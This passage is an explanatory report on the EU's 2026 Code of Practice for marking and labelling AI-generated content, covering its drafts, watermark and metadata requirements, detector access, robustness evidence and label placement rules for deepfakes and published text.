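# The EU Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content

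## From the law to the second draft, 2024 to March 2026

The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content ("the Code") is a voluntary European Union rulebook for marking and labelling text, images, audio and video that artificial intelligence has made or altered. Six independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published the final version on 10 June 2026. One half tells companies that build generative AI systems how to mark their output so that software can recognise it. The other half covers the visible or audible notices used by organisations that publish deepfakes or certain AI-written texts.

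Signing the Code is optional, but the duties behind it are binding under Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 50 applies from 2 August 2026, though systems already on the market have four more months to meet the marking duty. The European Commission's question-and-answer document, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, describes the Code as a way to show compliance that adds no obligations to those in the Act. It was hard to avoid adding any, because Article 50 covers marking in only three sentences and engineers need much more detail to build a marking system.

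### What Article 50 requires

Paragraph 2 applies to providers, which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as people, companies or public bodies that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and place it on the market or put it into service under their own name. If the system generates synthetic audio, images, video or text, the provider must ensure that the output carries a machine-readable mark and that others can detect it as artificial. The European Commission's *Article 50* also requires the marking technique to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. It does not define these terms, and providers must meet the requirements only as far as is technically feasible, with allowance for the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Because the state of the art changes, a mark that passes in 2026 may fail a few years later, once better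 ones are in common use.

The marking duty does not apply if a system only assists with standard editing, if it does not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning, or if the law authorises its use against crime.

Paragraph 4 applies to deployers, the people and organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity. They must disclose that content is AI-generated or altered if it is a deepfake or a text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. A deepfake is AI-generated or altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. This definition is broader than face swaps, and would seem to include a realistic fake picture of a real street under water.

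Paragraph 4 has several exceptions. Deployers need not disclose uses authorised by law to fight crime. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer only has to disclose that it exists, in a way that does not hamper enjoyment of the work. Text needs no label if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper whose editors check its AI-written articles can therefore print them without a notice. Someone who makes a deepfake in a purely personal capacity is not a deployer, so Article 50's only safeguard for that content is the provider's hidden mark.

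Under paragraph 5, people must receive the information clearly and distinguishably, no later than when they first encounter the content, and in a form that meets accessibility rules.

The Code is based on paragraph 7 of Article 50, which EU legislators have since rewritten. Under the original wording, still available in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 50 AI Act*, the AI Office (the Commission's unit for the Act) had to encourage codes of practice, and the Commission could approve a code by implementing act, a binding decision that fills in the detail of a law. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, removed that power of approval. The Commission must now assess whether following a code is adequate to ensure compliance with paragraphs 2 and 4, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the member states. If it finds a code inadequate, it may still write its own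 common rules.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) explains the change by stating that such codes do not need formal approval, because they have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity. A signatory therefore cannot prove compliance to a regulator just by having signed. The amendment came a month after the final Code, so the drafters worked under the old wording throughout.

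### The precedent: a code for AI models

When work on the code began, the press described it as the EU's second AI code, as in Agence Europe's *European Commission launches consultations on a second code of practice* (2025). The first was the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 ("the GPAI Code"). Much the same process produced both codes, with independent chairs writing successive drafts and stakeholders commenting on them.

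The GPAI Code is for makers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many distinct tasks and which others can build into products. It covers their duties on documentation and copyright under Article 53 and, for models with systemic risk, on safety under Article 55. Article 50 instead applies to AI systems, such as a finished chatbot or image generator, and to the people who use them. One company often makes both the model and the system, but the Act treats the two roles separately.

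The legal status differs too. Article 53(4) lets model makers rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but Article 50 has no equivalent provision.

### Six experts and a seven-month timetable

On 4 September 2025 the Commission opened a public consultation, announced in the press release *Commission launches consultation to develop guidelines and Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025). In a parallel call for participants, it gave organisations until 9 October to apply and expected the drafting to take about ten months (European Commission, 2025). The timetable was soon shortened. According to *European Commission Announces Work On Code Of Practice* (Liebermann, 2025), the process started on 5 November and was to last seven months, with a first draft in December and a second around March.

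The AI Office appointed the six experts and split them between two working groups. Kalina Bontcheva, who works on language technology, chaired the group on marking, with Dino Pedreschi (data mining) and Christian Riess (image forensics) as vice-chairs. Anja Bechmann, a digital media researcher, chaired the group on labelling, with Giovanni De Gregorio (law and technology) and Madalina Botan (political communication).

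Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2025), in *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, report 187 written submissions to the consultation, followed by three workshops on 17 and 18 November. The European Commission later gave a figure of "over 187 participants" for the whole process. It seems to have reused the number of submissions, since the chairs describe hundreds of people taking part.

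The Commission describes three rounds of consultation. The first informed the first draft. The second gathered comments on that draft until 23 January 2026, and the chairs held five meetings and workshops that month. The third gathered comments on the second draft until 30 March. Member states contributed through the AI Board, and members of the European Parliament who monitor the Act also contributed.

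The chairs left the question of whom and what Article 50 covers, including the key definitions and the reach of the exceptions, to separate guidelines that Commission officials were writing at the same time. Participants therefore had to comment on duties without knowing their exact scope.

### The first draft, December 2025

The first draft appeared on 17 December 2025, six weeks after the kick-off. The law firm Cooley called the draft's measures "expansive" in *EU AI Act* (2025).

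On marking, the chairs started from a technical premise: no single technique passed all four legal tests. They drew on several.

- Metadata is information attached to a file, and a cryptographic signature on it reveals later tampering.
- A watermark is an imperceptible change to the content itself, which a detector can recover.
- Fingerprinting reduces an output to a short identifier, which the provider stores and later compares with content of unknown origin.
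- Logging keeps a verbatim record of the output, usually text, for the same kind of comparison.

Metadata can hold a detailed, verifiable history, but a screenshot does not preserve it. Free-form text, such as a chat reply, cannot carry metadata because it is not contained in a file. A watermark can survive a screenshot but holds less information, and a short sentence has little room for one. Fingerprints and logs stay with the provider, so nobody can strip them from the content, but the provider must keep an archive of what its users generate.

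Bontcheva and colleagues therefore asked signatories to combine several marking methods. Signatories would embed a watermark in the content and, wherever the file format allowed it, add signed metadata recording what kind of operation the system had performed. They would also have to use fingerprinting or logging where metadata and watermarks left gaps. For text, they would offer a signed certificate that a user could use to prove which system had produced a passage. In mixed content, the marks would refer to one another so that a checker could tell if, for example, someone had replaced the picture and kept the text.

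The draft also partly defined the four words that the law had left undefined. Effective marking had to show people that an output was artificial, cheaply, in real time and without spoiling the output. Reliability meant low rates of two errors, flagging human work as AI-made and missing AI output, on samples that the developers had not used in training. A robust mark had to withstand cropping, compression, screen capture and paraphrasing, as well as deliberate attempts to remove it or copy it elsewhere. For interoperability, providers with their own techniques would either work towards shared verifiers or encode in each output how to find the right detector. The chairs set no numerical thresholds, so what counted as a "low" error rate remained open to argument.

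Anyone would be able to check content for free through a detector or an interface that returned a confidence score. A signatory that went out of business would hand its detector to the market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check compliance with the Act.

The draft's most extensive requirements were for signatories that also supplied models. They would have to build marking into their models before release, provide detectors for the models' output, and develop forensic detection, which recognises AI content from statistical traces without needing a mark. Makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, would encode a mark in those parameters during training. The chairs conceded in their glossary that the security of such a mark is "inherently limited", because the key is distributed with the model.

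The practical case for building marks into models was that one mark can serve every product built on the model, and the chairs recommended that small firms choose models that already had one. The legal case was weaker, because Article 50(2) names providers of AI systems, and a company that only supplies a model to others is not clearly one.

For labelling, the draft divided AI content into two categories. "Fully AI-generated" content had no authentic human-authored part, while "AI-assisted" content mixed human and AI work in a way that affected its meaning, accuracy or emotional tone. The second category could include beauty filters that change a person's apparent age, AI summaries of human writing, and noise removal that makes an interview seem to happen somewhere else. Until a common EU icon was ready, signatories would show the category in an icon based on the letters AI, or KI or IA in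 other languages. The design work was at an early stage, and one sample icon was made with a single prompt to the free version of ChatGPT.

The taxonomy also went further than the law. Article 50(4) requires a deployer to disclose that content "has been artificially generated or manipulated", but does not distinguish degrees of AI involvement. A publisher using the taxonomy would have had to decide how much AI had contributed to each item.

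The chairs listed the problems they had not solved and sought advice on how to mark software code and very short texts, and on whether the measures worked at all for AI agents, games, virtual reality and voice assistants.

### The second draft, March 2026

The European Commission published the second draft on 5 March 2026, presenting it as simpler, more flexible and less burdensome (*Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling*, 2026).

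The *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) now required two layers, signed metadata and a watermark. Very short texts no longer needed a watermark where none could work reliably. The compulsory metadata shrank to a few items: whether AI had generated or manipulated the content, an identifier that other layers could refer to, and directions to the provider's detector. Signatories could also use different techniques in future, or just one, if independently verified benchmarks showed that they did at least as well on all four tests.

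Fingerprinting and logging became optional, and the chairs added safeguards. Providers that chose to keep such records would limit them to outputs and give users control over what was stored and for how long. The draft ruled out any reading that would create a general commitment to retain prompts.

The chairs now only encouraged model-level marking, and they dropped the duty to encode a mark in open weights. For systems and models under free and open licences, it was enough to tell users in the documentation not to remove marks.

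One new requirement went against the general loosening. Signatories would add a further, publicly readable watermark to audio, images and video. If an image loses its metadata online, a checker can read this watermark to identify the provider's detection tool and the missing metadata record. The checker can then consult the record or use the tool to look for the secure watermark. The public watermark proves nothing by itself, since a forger could remove or imitate it, so the chairs exempted it from the test of resistance to attack. To make the public watermarks useful, signatories would help the Commission build a shared repository of them and of detector addresses.

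The chairs replaced the labelling taxonomy with design and placement rules that any icon, label or disclaimer could satisfy. They also proposed an optional EU icon that deployers could use for free. A task force would later develop an interactive version that could show exactly what AI had changed. A little of the old distinction survived in the metadata and in optional wording such as "Generated with AI" or "Manipulated with AI".

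Several smaller changes mostly lightened the load as well:

| Subject | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| History of edits | Signatories record AI and human steps where technically possible | Recommended only |
| Tool for adding a visible label | Providers build it in and switch it on by default | Optional for providers, and users decide whether to apply it |
| Forensic detection | Required of signatories that supply models | Optional |
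| Letters in the icon | AI, or a translation such as KI or IA | AI, in English |
| Place of the label on text | For example at the top, beside the text or after the last sentence | For example at the top or near the headline |
| Proof of editorial review | Responsible person, procedures, date of approval, reference to the approved version | Responsible person and procedures, with that person's contact details made public |
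| Reports of missing labels | Signatories open a confidential channel | Channel encouraged, prompt correction still required |

### Why the chairs gave ground

Bontcheva and colleagues gave one general reason for the retreat, which was that they had made elements of the first draft voluntary where they went beyond the Act's obligations. This is convincing for the duties on model makers, because Article 50(2) addresses systems, and a code presented as adding nothing to the law could hardly bind companies as model makers. It is also convincing for the recording of human edits, which are not AI output.

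It explains fingerprinting less well, because a provider whose watermark fails on some kind of content might need a log to meet the legal tests. The draft cites other considerations here, namely privacy, security, cost and the difficulty of keeping such archives at scale.

Neither draft attributes a change to a named submission. The chairs mention industry, academia and civil society in general terms, and say that they tried to balance conflicting views. Some clauses suggest whose concerns they had heard, though these inferences from the text cannot show who asked first or pushed hardest. Publishers gained language protecting editorial independence and journalistic sources, and permission to rely on their existing editorial procedures. Developers of open-source models were relieved of an awkward technical duty. Rightsholders gained a statement in the second draft that a label does not replace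 any consent the law requires from them or from the person depicted. Fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups are named among those who must have free access to detection.

The change burdens small companies that build on other people's models. Under the second draft, such a company could rely on its model supplier's marking only if the supplier had adhered to the Code and demonstrated compliance to the AI Office and the market surveillance authorities. If the supplier had not joined the Code, the company would have to arrange marking itself. In either case, the company remained responsible for its output. The first draft would not have fully solved this problem, because it too could bind only model makers that chose to sign. But under the second draft, a model maker could sign for its systems without taking on any duty for its models.

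In March, the chairs were still asking for advice on interoperability and called their icon designs "rough first iterations". The Commission had not yet assessed whether a common EU-wide detection interface was feasible. It expected the final text by early June, which would leave companies about two months before Article 50 began to apply.

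## The final Code of June 2026: marking and detecting AI content

The final text kept the second draft's basic design but loosened several of its technical demands. Section 1, the half for providers, has four commitments. Signatories must mark their output, give others the means to detect the marks, meet the four quality requirements set by law, and test and document their compliance.

The Code uses three words to show how binding each measure is. "Will" introduces a mandatory measure, which market surveillance authorities monitor. "Encouraged" introduces a recommendation, and "may" introduces an option or a free choice of method. The European Commission's text treats the "will" measures as necessary to comply with the Act itself. Authorities can therefore use a missed measure as an argument against a signatory, although meeting all of them does not conclusively prove compliance.

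Makers of separately sold AI models and firms that specialise in marking technology can also sign the Code, to show customers that their marks meet the rules. A small company can use such a supplier's marks and test results, but is still responsible for its own output. The supplier no longer has to sign the Code first, as the second draft required.

### Two layers, and when one is enough

Audio, images, video and "containerised" text (text inside a structured file, such as a PDF or Word document) need two marks, digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The metadata must record whether AI generated or manipulated the content and, if the time is available to the system, include a time stamp. The final Code drops the other metadata items that the second draft required.

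Free-form text, which cannot carry metadata, needs only the watermark. The boundary between free-form text and containers is unclear in places. The glossary lists HTML files as containers but gives website text as an example of free-form text, and most website text is delivered in an HTML file.

One layer is also enough for a generative system built into a physical product, if its output is mainly instructive and technical measures stop that output from leaving the product. The chairs give no example, but a machine that guides its operator through a repair seems to fit. If the single layer is metadata, the robustness requirement does not apply.

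Like the second draft, the final Code lets signatories use other techniques, or a single one, if they can prove equal performance. No recognised benchmarks exist yet, so for now they can do this with documented internal tests, which the authorities may review. Metadata alone would probably fail, because a screenshot does not preserve it. Fingerprinting and logging remain optional and cannot replace the marks.

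Signatories must also try to preserve metadata on files that users feed into their systems, forbid users from removing it, and not offer tools meant to defeat the marks. The final Code keeps the second draft's lighter rule for open-source systems.

### How signed metadata works

The main open standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. C2PA's *Content Credentials* describes a structure of statements, called assertions, inside a signed "claim". For an AI-generated image, the process runs as follows:

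1. The image generator writes assertions about the file, for example that an AI system created it.
2. It computes a hash of the image data, a short string that changes if even one byte changes, and adds it to the assertions. C2PA calls this a hard binding, because it ties the statements to one exact file.
3. It combines the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with a private key. A certificate links that key to a named signer. C2PA (2025) uses the existing X.509 certificate format, which also secures websites.
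4. Software that later checks the file verifies the signature, and then whether the certificate comes from a trusted issuer and is still valid. It also recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one.

If everything matches, the named signer made these statements about exactly this file, but the statements could still be false. The hash is so sensitive that harmless recompression breaks the match, just as forgery does. Often there is no metadata left to check, because websites and apps strip it by accident, as *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) points out.

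Valid metadata can also contradict a valid watermark. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) deliberately creates this conflict in 500 watermarked AI images whose signed metadata presents them as human-edited. Section 1 has no rule for which mark should prevail. Detectors only have to show, where feasible, which mark a result is based on.

The Code does not mention C2PA. Signatories must adopt "relevant established standards or best practices" for metadata, and IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, concludes that only C2PA meets the criteria for signed metadata. The chairs' wording supports this, since they write that interoperability standards are still missing for every kind of mark except signed metadata. IPTC is probably right in practice, though a signatory could legally use another established standard if one emerged. IPTC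 also reads the Code's encouragement of richer metadata as support for one type of C2PA assertion, but there is less clear support for that reading in the text.

### Why short texts are exempt

Text shorter than 200 tokens needs no watermark. A token is the unit in which a language model generates text, either a word or part of one. The minimum length has a statistical basis, which can be illustrated with a simple method from 2023, though signatories need not use that method.

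*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that randomly splits the model's vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list before each new token. The previous token determines the split, so a detector that knows the rule can reconstruct the lists. The model gives green tokens a small bonus when it chooses the next one. Readers notice nothing, but the text contains more green tokens than chance would produce.

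The detector counts the green tokens and calculates how surprising the count is. If the green list holds half the vocabulary, the score for a text with *T* tokens, *G* of them green, is

*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / (√*T* / 2)

Unmarked text should score around 0. If 60% of the tokens are green, the score depends only on the length:

| Tokens | Green tokens | *z* | False alarms per million unmarked texts, if the detector flags this score or higher |
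|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 2.8 | about 2,300 |
| 400 | 240 | 4.0 | about 32 |
| 800 | 480 | 5.7 | fewer than 1 |

The share of green tokens is the same in each row, but the longer text gives far stronger evidence. At the lowest threshold, a school that checked a million honest 200-token essays would wrongly flag about 2,300. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a threshold of 4, which requires 129 green tokens in a 200-token text. The detector would then miss about eight in nine texts of that length whose watermark produces 60% green tokens on average.

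Real error rates can be higher than the formula predicts. A human-written text that repeats one phrase can contain many green tokens by chance, unless the detector counts each repeated phrase only once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also notes that *z*-scores produce more false positives in practice than in theory.

A stronger bonus makes short texts easier to detect. In their own test, Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a bonus that made about 80% of tokens green and detected 98.4% of 200-token texts at the threshold of 4. But a strong bonus can push the model towards worse words, and it does little when the next word is nearly certain, as "Obama" is after "Barack".

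Companies that want to leave the model's word choices undisturbed use gentler watermarks, which are hard to detect at 200 tokens. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text, Google's text watermark, on two openly available models. They used the setting that leaves each response's quality unchanged and allowed 1% false positives. The detector found 39% of marked prose at 200 tokens and 56–59% at 400. A company's own system may do better, since the researchers used a simple detector and could not test commercial deployments. The chairs justify the 200-token threshold by saying that current techniques work at that length with "at least a basic level of reliability", but a detector that misses three in five marked texts barely meets that description. They expect the threshold to fall as methods improve.

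### Access to detectors

Signatories must provide a way to detect every kind of mark they use. They can release software, run an online service, or publish a specification that others can use to build a detector. If the general public may see the content, the public must have access to the detector. A provider can limit access to the people who see the content if it stays within, for example, a professional tool with safeguards against wider distribution.

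Detection is free, with one exception. A signatory with fewer than one million monthly users and substantial running costs may charge a reasonable fee to someone who sends an unusually large number of requests. Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions and civil society groups always get free access without limits on volume.

Signatories may restrict detectors for free-form text to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as journalists and researchers, until better methods become standard, because these detectors are less reliable than detectors for other content. This reduces false accusations by people who do not understand error rates, but it also means that an ordinary reader who suspects a chatbot wrote a message may have no official way to check.

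When people submit content for checking, signatories must delete it immediately after the check and may use it for little else, though they can keep minimal traffic logs for security. Users can ask for a digitally signed copy of the result.

A provider can retire a detector only if the replacement works at least as well and still recognises older content. The final Code keeps the first draft's rule for providers that close down, so the market surveillance authorities could still check old content, but the public might not be able to.

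### Finding the right detector

A detector usually recognises only one provider's watermark. As IPTC describes the situation, fact-checkers have to upload an image to each provider's system in turn. The second draft's solution was a compulsory public watermark. The final Code instead gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to adopt at least one of four solutions:

- a standard access method, through which shared tools can send queries to the relevant detectors and interpret the answers;
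- a "signpost", a publicly readable mark in the content that shows which detector to use;
- a shared detector, run by a group of signatories that any other signatory can join;
- another solution that achieves comparable interoperability.

The deadline is six months after Article 50 starts to apply. Until then, signatories must at least tell the Commission and others how to access their detectors.

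The choice avoids forcing an extra watermark on providers that already have a good alternative, but it could leave people checking content with several partial systems. The chairs tried to limit this risk by requiring, for example, that a shared detector be able to work with other solutions. However, no signatory has to help build a single service that covers everyone.

When a provider that chose the signpost generates an image, its system embeds a secure watermark and a signpost in the pixels. It signs the metadata last, because the hash has to match the finished file. A user may then post the image on a site that recompresses it and strips the metadata. The Code only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata, and it does not bind other platforms.

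A journalist downloads the picture and opens a checking tool. The tool finds no metadata, so it reads the signpost and sends the image to the provider's detector. The detector finds the secure watermark and reports that AI generated or altered the picture, and that this result is based on a watermark. The provider then deletes the uploaded copy.

If the site's processing had destroyed the signpost, the tool would have had to try providers one by one. The journalist would also have learned little from a negative result, because the picture could have been a real photograph, the output of a system that adds no marks, or a marked image whose watermark did not survive.

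### Tests without a pass mark

Signatories must test their marks and detectors under realistic conditions before they release a system and regularly afterwards. To test reliability, they measure error rates on content of varied length, size and subject, including content that does not carry their marks. To test robustness, they repeat the measurements after typical processing. The chairs' demanding list of typical processing includes cropping, paraphrasing, translating into another language and back, and playing a sound through a loudspeaker and recording it again. Signatories must also assess resistance to deliberate attacks.

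Like the first draft, the final text sets no numerical threshold that detectors must meet. Effectiveness depends on whether people understand the results. The chairs apply the tests to all the marks together, so strong metadata can partly make up for a weak watermark. Signatories use their own benchmarks until the AI Office endorses common ones.

A fixed threshold would have been hard to set, since the same figure could be easy to meet for images and impossible for text. But without one, two providers with very different error rates can both report that they comply. Nemecek and colleagues add that existing benchmarks use different text lengths, types of editing and false-positive rates, so a system could pass one benchmark and fail another.

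*Watermarking* (2026) proposes a statistical method for Article 50 audits that would set separate limits for wrongly attributing content to a provider and wrongly clearing it, though someone would still have to choose those limits. Outsiders also cannot easily check watermarks on their own. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, examined a deployed text watermark without its secret key and reached an inconclusive result.

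### How well watermarks survive ordinary processing

The best results are for images. Gowal and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, put watermarks on 10,000 photographs and applied 30 common changes, such as cropping, compression and colour shifts. With detectors set to a false-positive rate of 0.1%, SynthID-O, a version of Google's image watermark for outside partners, was still detectable in 99.98% of cases, and in 99.72% when every change was at its most severe. Seven rival watermarks were detected in between about 66% and 91% of cases in the main test. Google chose the changes and tested its own product, so an independent test might show a smaller lead.

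Watermarks that anyone can verify without a secret held by the provider would suit the Code's aim of open detection. *PP-Mark* (2026) reports results for one such design at a false-positive rate of up to 1%. Its detector found 94% of marked images after heavy JPEG compression. After images were cropped to 75% of their original area, it found 87% of those from one generator and 74% from another.

Audio watermarks are less dependable. In *SoK*, Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) tested nine of them on speech and music, against 22 types of distortion in 109 settings. No watermark survived all the distortions, which ranged from noise and compression to re-recording and AI voice conversion. *P2Mark* (2025) compares three speech watermarks under milder distortions. All three performed well under pink noise but poorly under white noise and a filter that removes high frequencies.

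AI-based audio compression is a newer problem for watermarks because it rebuilds the sound as well as shrinking the file. Juvela (2026) found in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* that speech watermarks remain vulnerable to it. Training the watermark on some of these compression systems gave promising protection against others, so this weakness may be fixable.

For text, the result depends on how much of the wording changes. *ByteMark* (2026) compares five watermarks after 15% of the words are randomly deleted or 15% extra tokens are inserted. For four of them, including SynthID-Text, the detector still ranked a marked text above a human one more than 95% of the time, well above the 78–82% that Nemecek and colleagues measured on unedited prose. Differences in models and prompts probably explain much of the gap. Good ranking also does not ensure that a detector with a fixed threshold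 will catch most edited texts.

Rewriting damages text watermarks far more. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports that a detector initially recognised 59 SynthID texts, but only one of them after paraphrasing. It also cites a 2025 test in which detection fell to about 50% after paraphrasing and 23% after translation. People paraphrase and translate AI text for ordinary reasons, and the chairs count both as typical processing. A signatory's text watermark is therefore likely to fail part of the Code's robustness test, and free-form text has no second layer to fall back on. The signatory would have to argue that nothing better is technically feasible.

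### The industry's objections

Companies had raised many of these problems before the Code was final. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) published an industry roundtable's views on 22 May, less than three weeks before the final text. Amazon supported the event, and participants included the AI image and video companies Black Forest Labs and Synthesia.

The participants doubted that watermarks worked reliably enough for all kinds of content, and warned that false positives could mislead people. They also said that output passing through several companies' models was difficult to mark, and that video watermarking had increased bandwidth demand by about 20% in some implementations. According to the participants, no other major jurisdiction required two layers of marking or watermarks in free-form text. Clifford Chance concluded that watermarking should be voluntary or, if not, that all free-form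 text should be exempt. It also wanted regular testing to be recommended rather than required.

The chairs rejected the main requests. The final Code still requires two layers of marking, a watermark on longer text, and testing. The chairs addressed some practical concerns. Expert-only access limits the harm from unreliable text detectors, and companies can rely on marks and tests from their suppliers. The testing rules are also less detailed and no longer require periodic re-evaluation of detection thresholds. The response to the cost objection was the weakest, since small companies have simpler paperwork and can charge heavy users of their detectors but must still apply both marks.

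Participants were especially worried that watermarking software code could break programs by changing even a few tokens. Nemecek and colleagues tested this on 364 programming problems. On one model, the watermark made no measurable difference to the share of programs that worked. On the other, the share fell from 63.8% to 60.7%. The detector could barely tell marked code from unmarked code. Section 1 has no exemption for code, although the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treated short sequences of symbols, such as source code, as outside the marking duty.

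## The final Code of June 2026: labels for deepfakes and published text

Hidden marks only help people who check for them, so Section 2 of the Code covers notices that audiences can see or hear. It binds signatories only as deployers, when they release deepfakes or publish AI-written text on matters of public interest without an editor taking responsibility for it. A signatory that uses AI to summarise internal memos or draw a cartoon does not have to label the output.

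Section 2 encourages signatories that run online platforms to offer a suitable label in their upload tools, but it does not make platforms responsible for labelling their users' posts.

### What a label contains

The label's main visual element must be the capital letters "AI", at the same height. Signatories use the English abbreviation unless a national language law rules that out. They can choose the size, colour and typeface as long as people can read and recognise the label. Smashing Magazine's *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (2026) warns designers that the sparkle symbol found in many apps is probably not enough, because it usually indicates an AI-powered feature. A sparkle alone does not meet the requirements of Section 2, because it lacks the letters.

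Signatories can design their own label or use a free EU icon, which comes in three variants:

- "AI" with the word "GENERATED", for content made entirely by AI;
- "AI" with the word "MODIFIED", for existing content that AI has partly changed;
- "AI" alone, for deployers that add their own wording or an interactive layer with more information.

The first two variants bring back, as an option, a simpler form of the distinction that the chairs dropped after the first draft. Only the two letters are compulsory, but Section 2 encourages signatories to also state whether AI generated or modified the content, and what it changed, such as a face.

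Audio without a screen needs a short spoken disclaimer, in the language of the content or in English. A signatory can use a distinctive sound instead if it teaches listeners what the sound means. Labels must also comply with EU accessibility law, for example by working with screen readers.

### Where the label goes

People must be able to recognise a label immediately, without clicking on anything, and no later than their first exposure to the content. The label normally sits inside the content or in an overlay that appears on it, so a line in the description below a video would probably not be enough.

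| Content | Placement |
|---|---|
| Image | On the image and clear of other overlays, for example in the top right corner |
| Video | At the beginning, after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals |
| Live video | As for other video, so that people who tune in late also see a label |
| Audio | A disclaimer at the beginning and, where appropriate, reminders at regular intervals and at least after interruptions, plus a visual label if there is a screen |
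| Text | Near the headline, above the text or in a publication notice at the start |
| Single words or brief phrases | If a label would make them hard to read, a notice beside them or at the start of the session |

Suppose a campaign group that has signed the Code releases a six-minute AI video of a health minister announcing hospital closures. The minister never said any of it, but the video looks real. An advertising break interrupts it after three minutes.

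The group must show an "AI" label on the picture from the start and again after the break. It should also repeat the label at intervals where possible, so that a clip cut from the video is more likely to carry it. A spoken warning can accompany the label but not replace it. The "MODIFIED" icon fits if the group altered real footage of the minister, and the "GENERATED" icon fits if AI made the whole video.

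### Art and satire

Suppose a comedy programme shows the same video, and the host introduces it as a sketch. The lighter regime applies because the work is evidently satirical. The programme still needs a label with the letters "AI", and viewers must be able to notice it by the time they first see the deepfake. But the label can appear in the opening credits or, online, beside the video player, and the programme does not have to repeat it after the advertising break.

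Cinemas, galleries and festivals can put the notice on a ticket, in a leaflet or at the entrance, and a film on disc can carry it on the packaging. The chairs also list end credits as a possible place, which is hard to reconcile with their timing rule because end credits appear after the audience has seen the deepfake.

The lighter regime allows disclosures that are lost if a viewer cuts the sketch out of the programme and posts it. The clip would not include a label in the opening credits or beside the player, or the host's introduction. Section 2 encourages signatories to work with distributors to preserve labels, but it cannot bind a viewer who posts the clip for personal reasons.

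### Text with an editor

The AI Act exempts text from labelling only if it meets two conditions: human review or editorial control, and editorial responsibility. But the European Commission's text of the Code defines published text as text that meets neither condition. Read literally, this definition would exempt an article that nobody checked, as long as a publisher was responsible for it. This looks like a drafting slip, since Commitment 4, which sets out how to use the exception, requires both conditions, and the Act would prevail in any case.

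Suppose a local news website has signed the Code, and its AI system writes and automatically publishes an article on council election results. The website must put an "AI" label near the headline or in another permitted place. If a journalist had written the article and AI had only added a paragraph on turnout, the website could label that paragraph alone.

The next day an editor checks a similar article before publication, and the website takes editorial responsibility for it. The article needs no label, but the proof required depends on who publishes it.

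A media service provider, a legal category that includes newspapers and broadcasters, can rely on its existing editorial procedures if it is subject to editorial standards and media regulation or self-regulation. The news website would probably qualify and need no new paperwork.

Other signatories, such as a charity that publishes election guides, need a policy for review before publication. The policy must give the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and outline the procedures and staff that ensure adequate review. The charity must also publish contact details, though these can be for a function, such as an editorial desk, instead of a named person.

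Neither kind of publisher has to record who checked a particular article. This saves work, but an authority that suspects an editor of approving hundreds of AI articles without reading them would have little evidence. The Code requires "adequate" review but does not specify how thorough it must be.

The exception covers only text. If the news website illustrates its article with a realistic AI picture of voters queuing at the town hall, the picture needs a label even if an editor approved it.

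### How the icon performed in tests

Annex 1 of the Code reports that researchers tested various icon designs with people in several member states. They measured whether people noticed, recognised and understood the icons, and how the icons affected trust and how authentic the content seemed. People noticed all the designs easily, but versions with a word such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and clear. Participants said that explicit wording made it clearer what AI had done.

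The annex does not name the countries or give the number of participants, the full list of designs or any scores, so readers cannot judge how much the wording helped. It says the findings and methodology will be made public. The Commission's later guidance goes slightly further, stating that adding text to the basic icon improved performance on all measures, according to PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline*.

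The chairs responded by adding words to two of the three icons, but they did not make the words compulsory. A signatory can therefore comply by using the icon that has only letters, which people found less clear.

### What labels do to belief

According to the chairs, labels are meant to show that content has an artificial origin, not whether people should trust it. Experiments suggest that a label can still affect whether audiences trust the content.

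Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, ran two survey experiments in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans in total. Each participant saw one social media post with a misleading AI image, either unlabelled or with one of several labels. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect. A "Manipulated" label reduced it by 0.27. Labels that only identified the image as AI-generated had little effect on whether people said they would share the post.

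The EU icon's wording is close to that of the weaker label. This suits the chairs' stated purpose, but it also means the icon may do little to slow the spread of a deceptive video.

That study used only misleading posts, so it could not measure how labels affect true information. *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Participants judged 24 posts that combined a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-generated image. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels, and one saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts.

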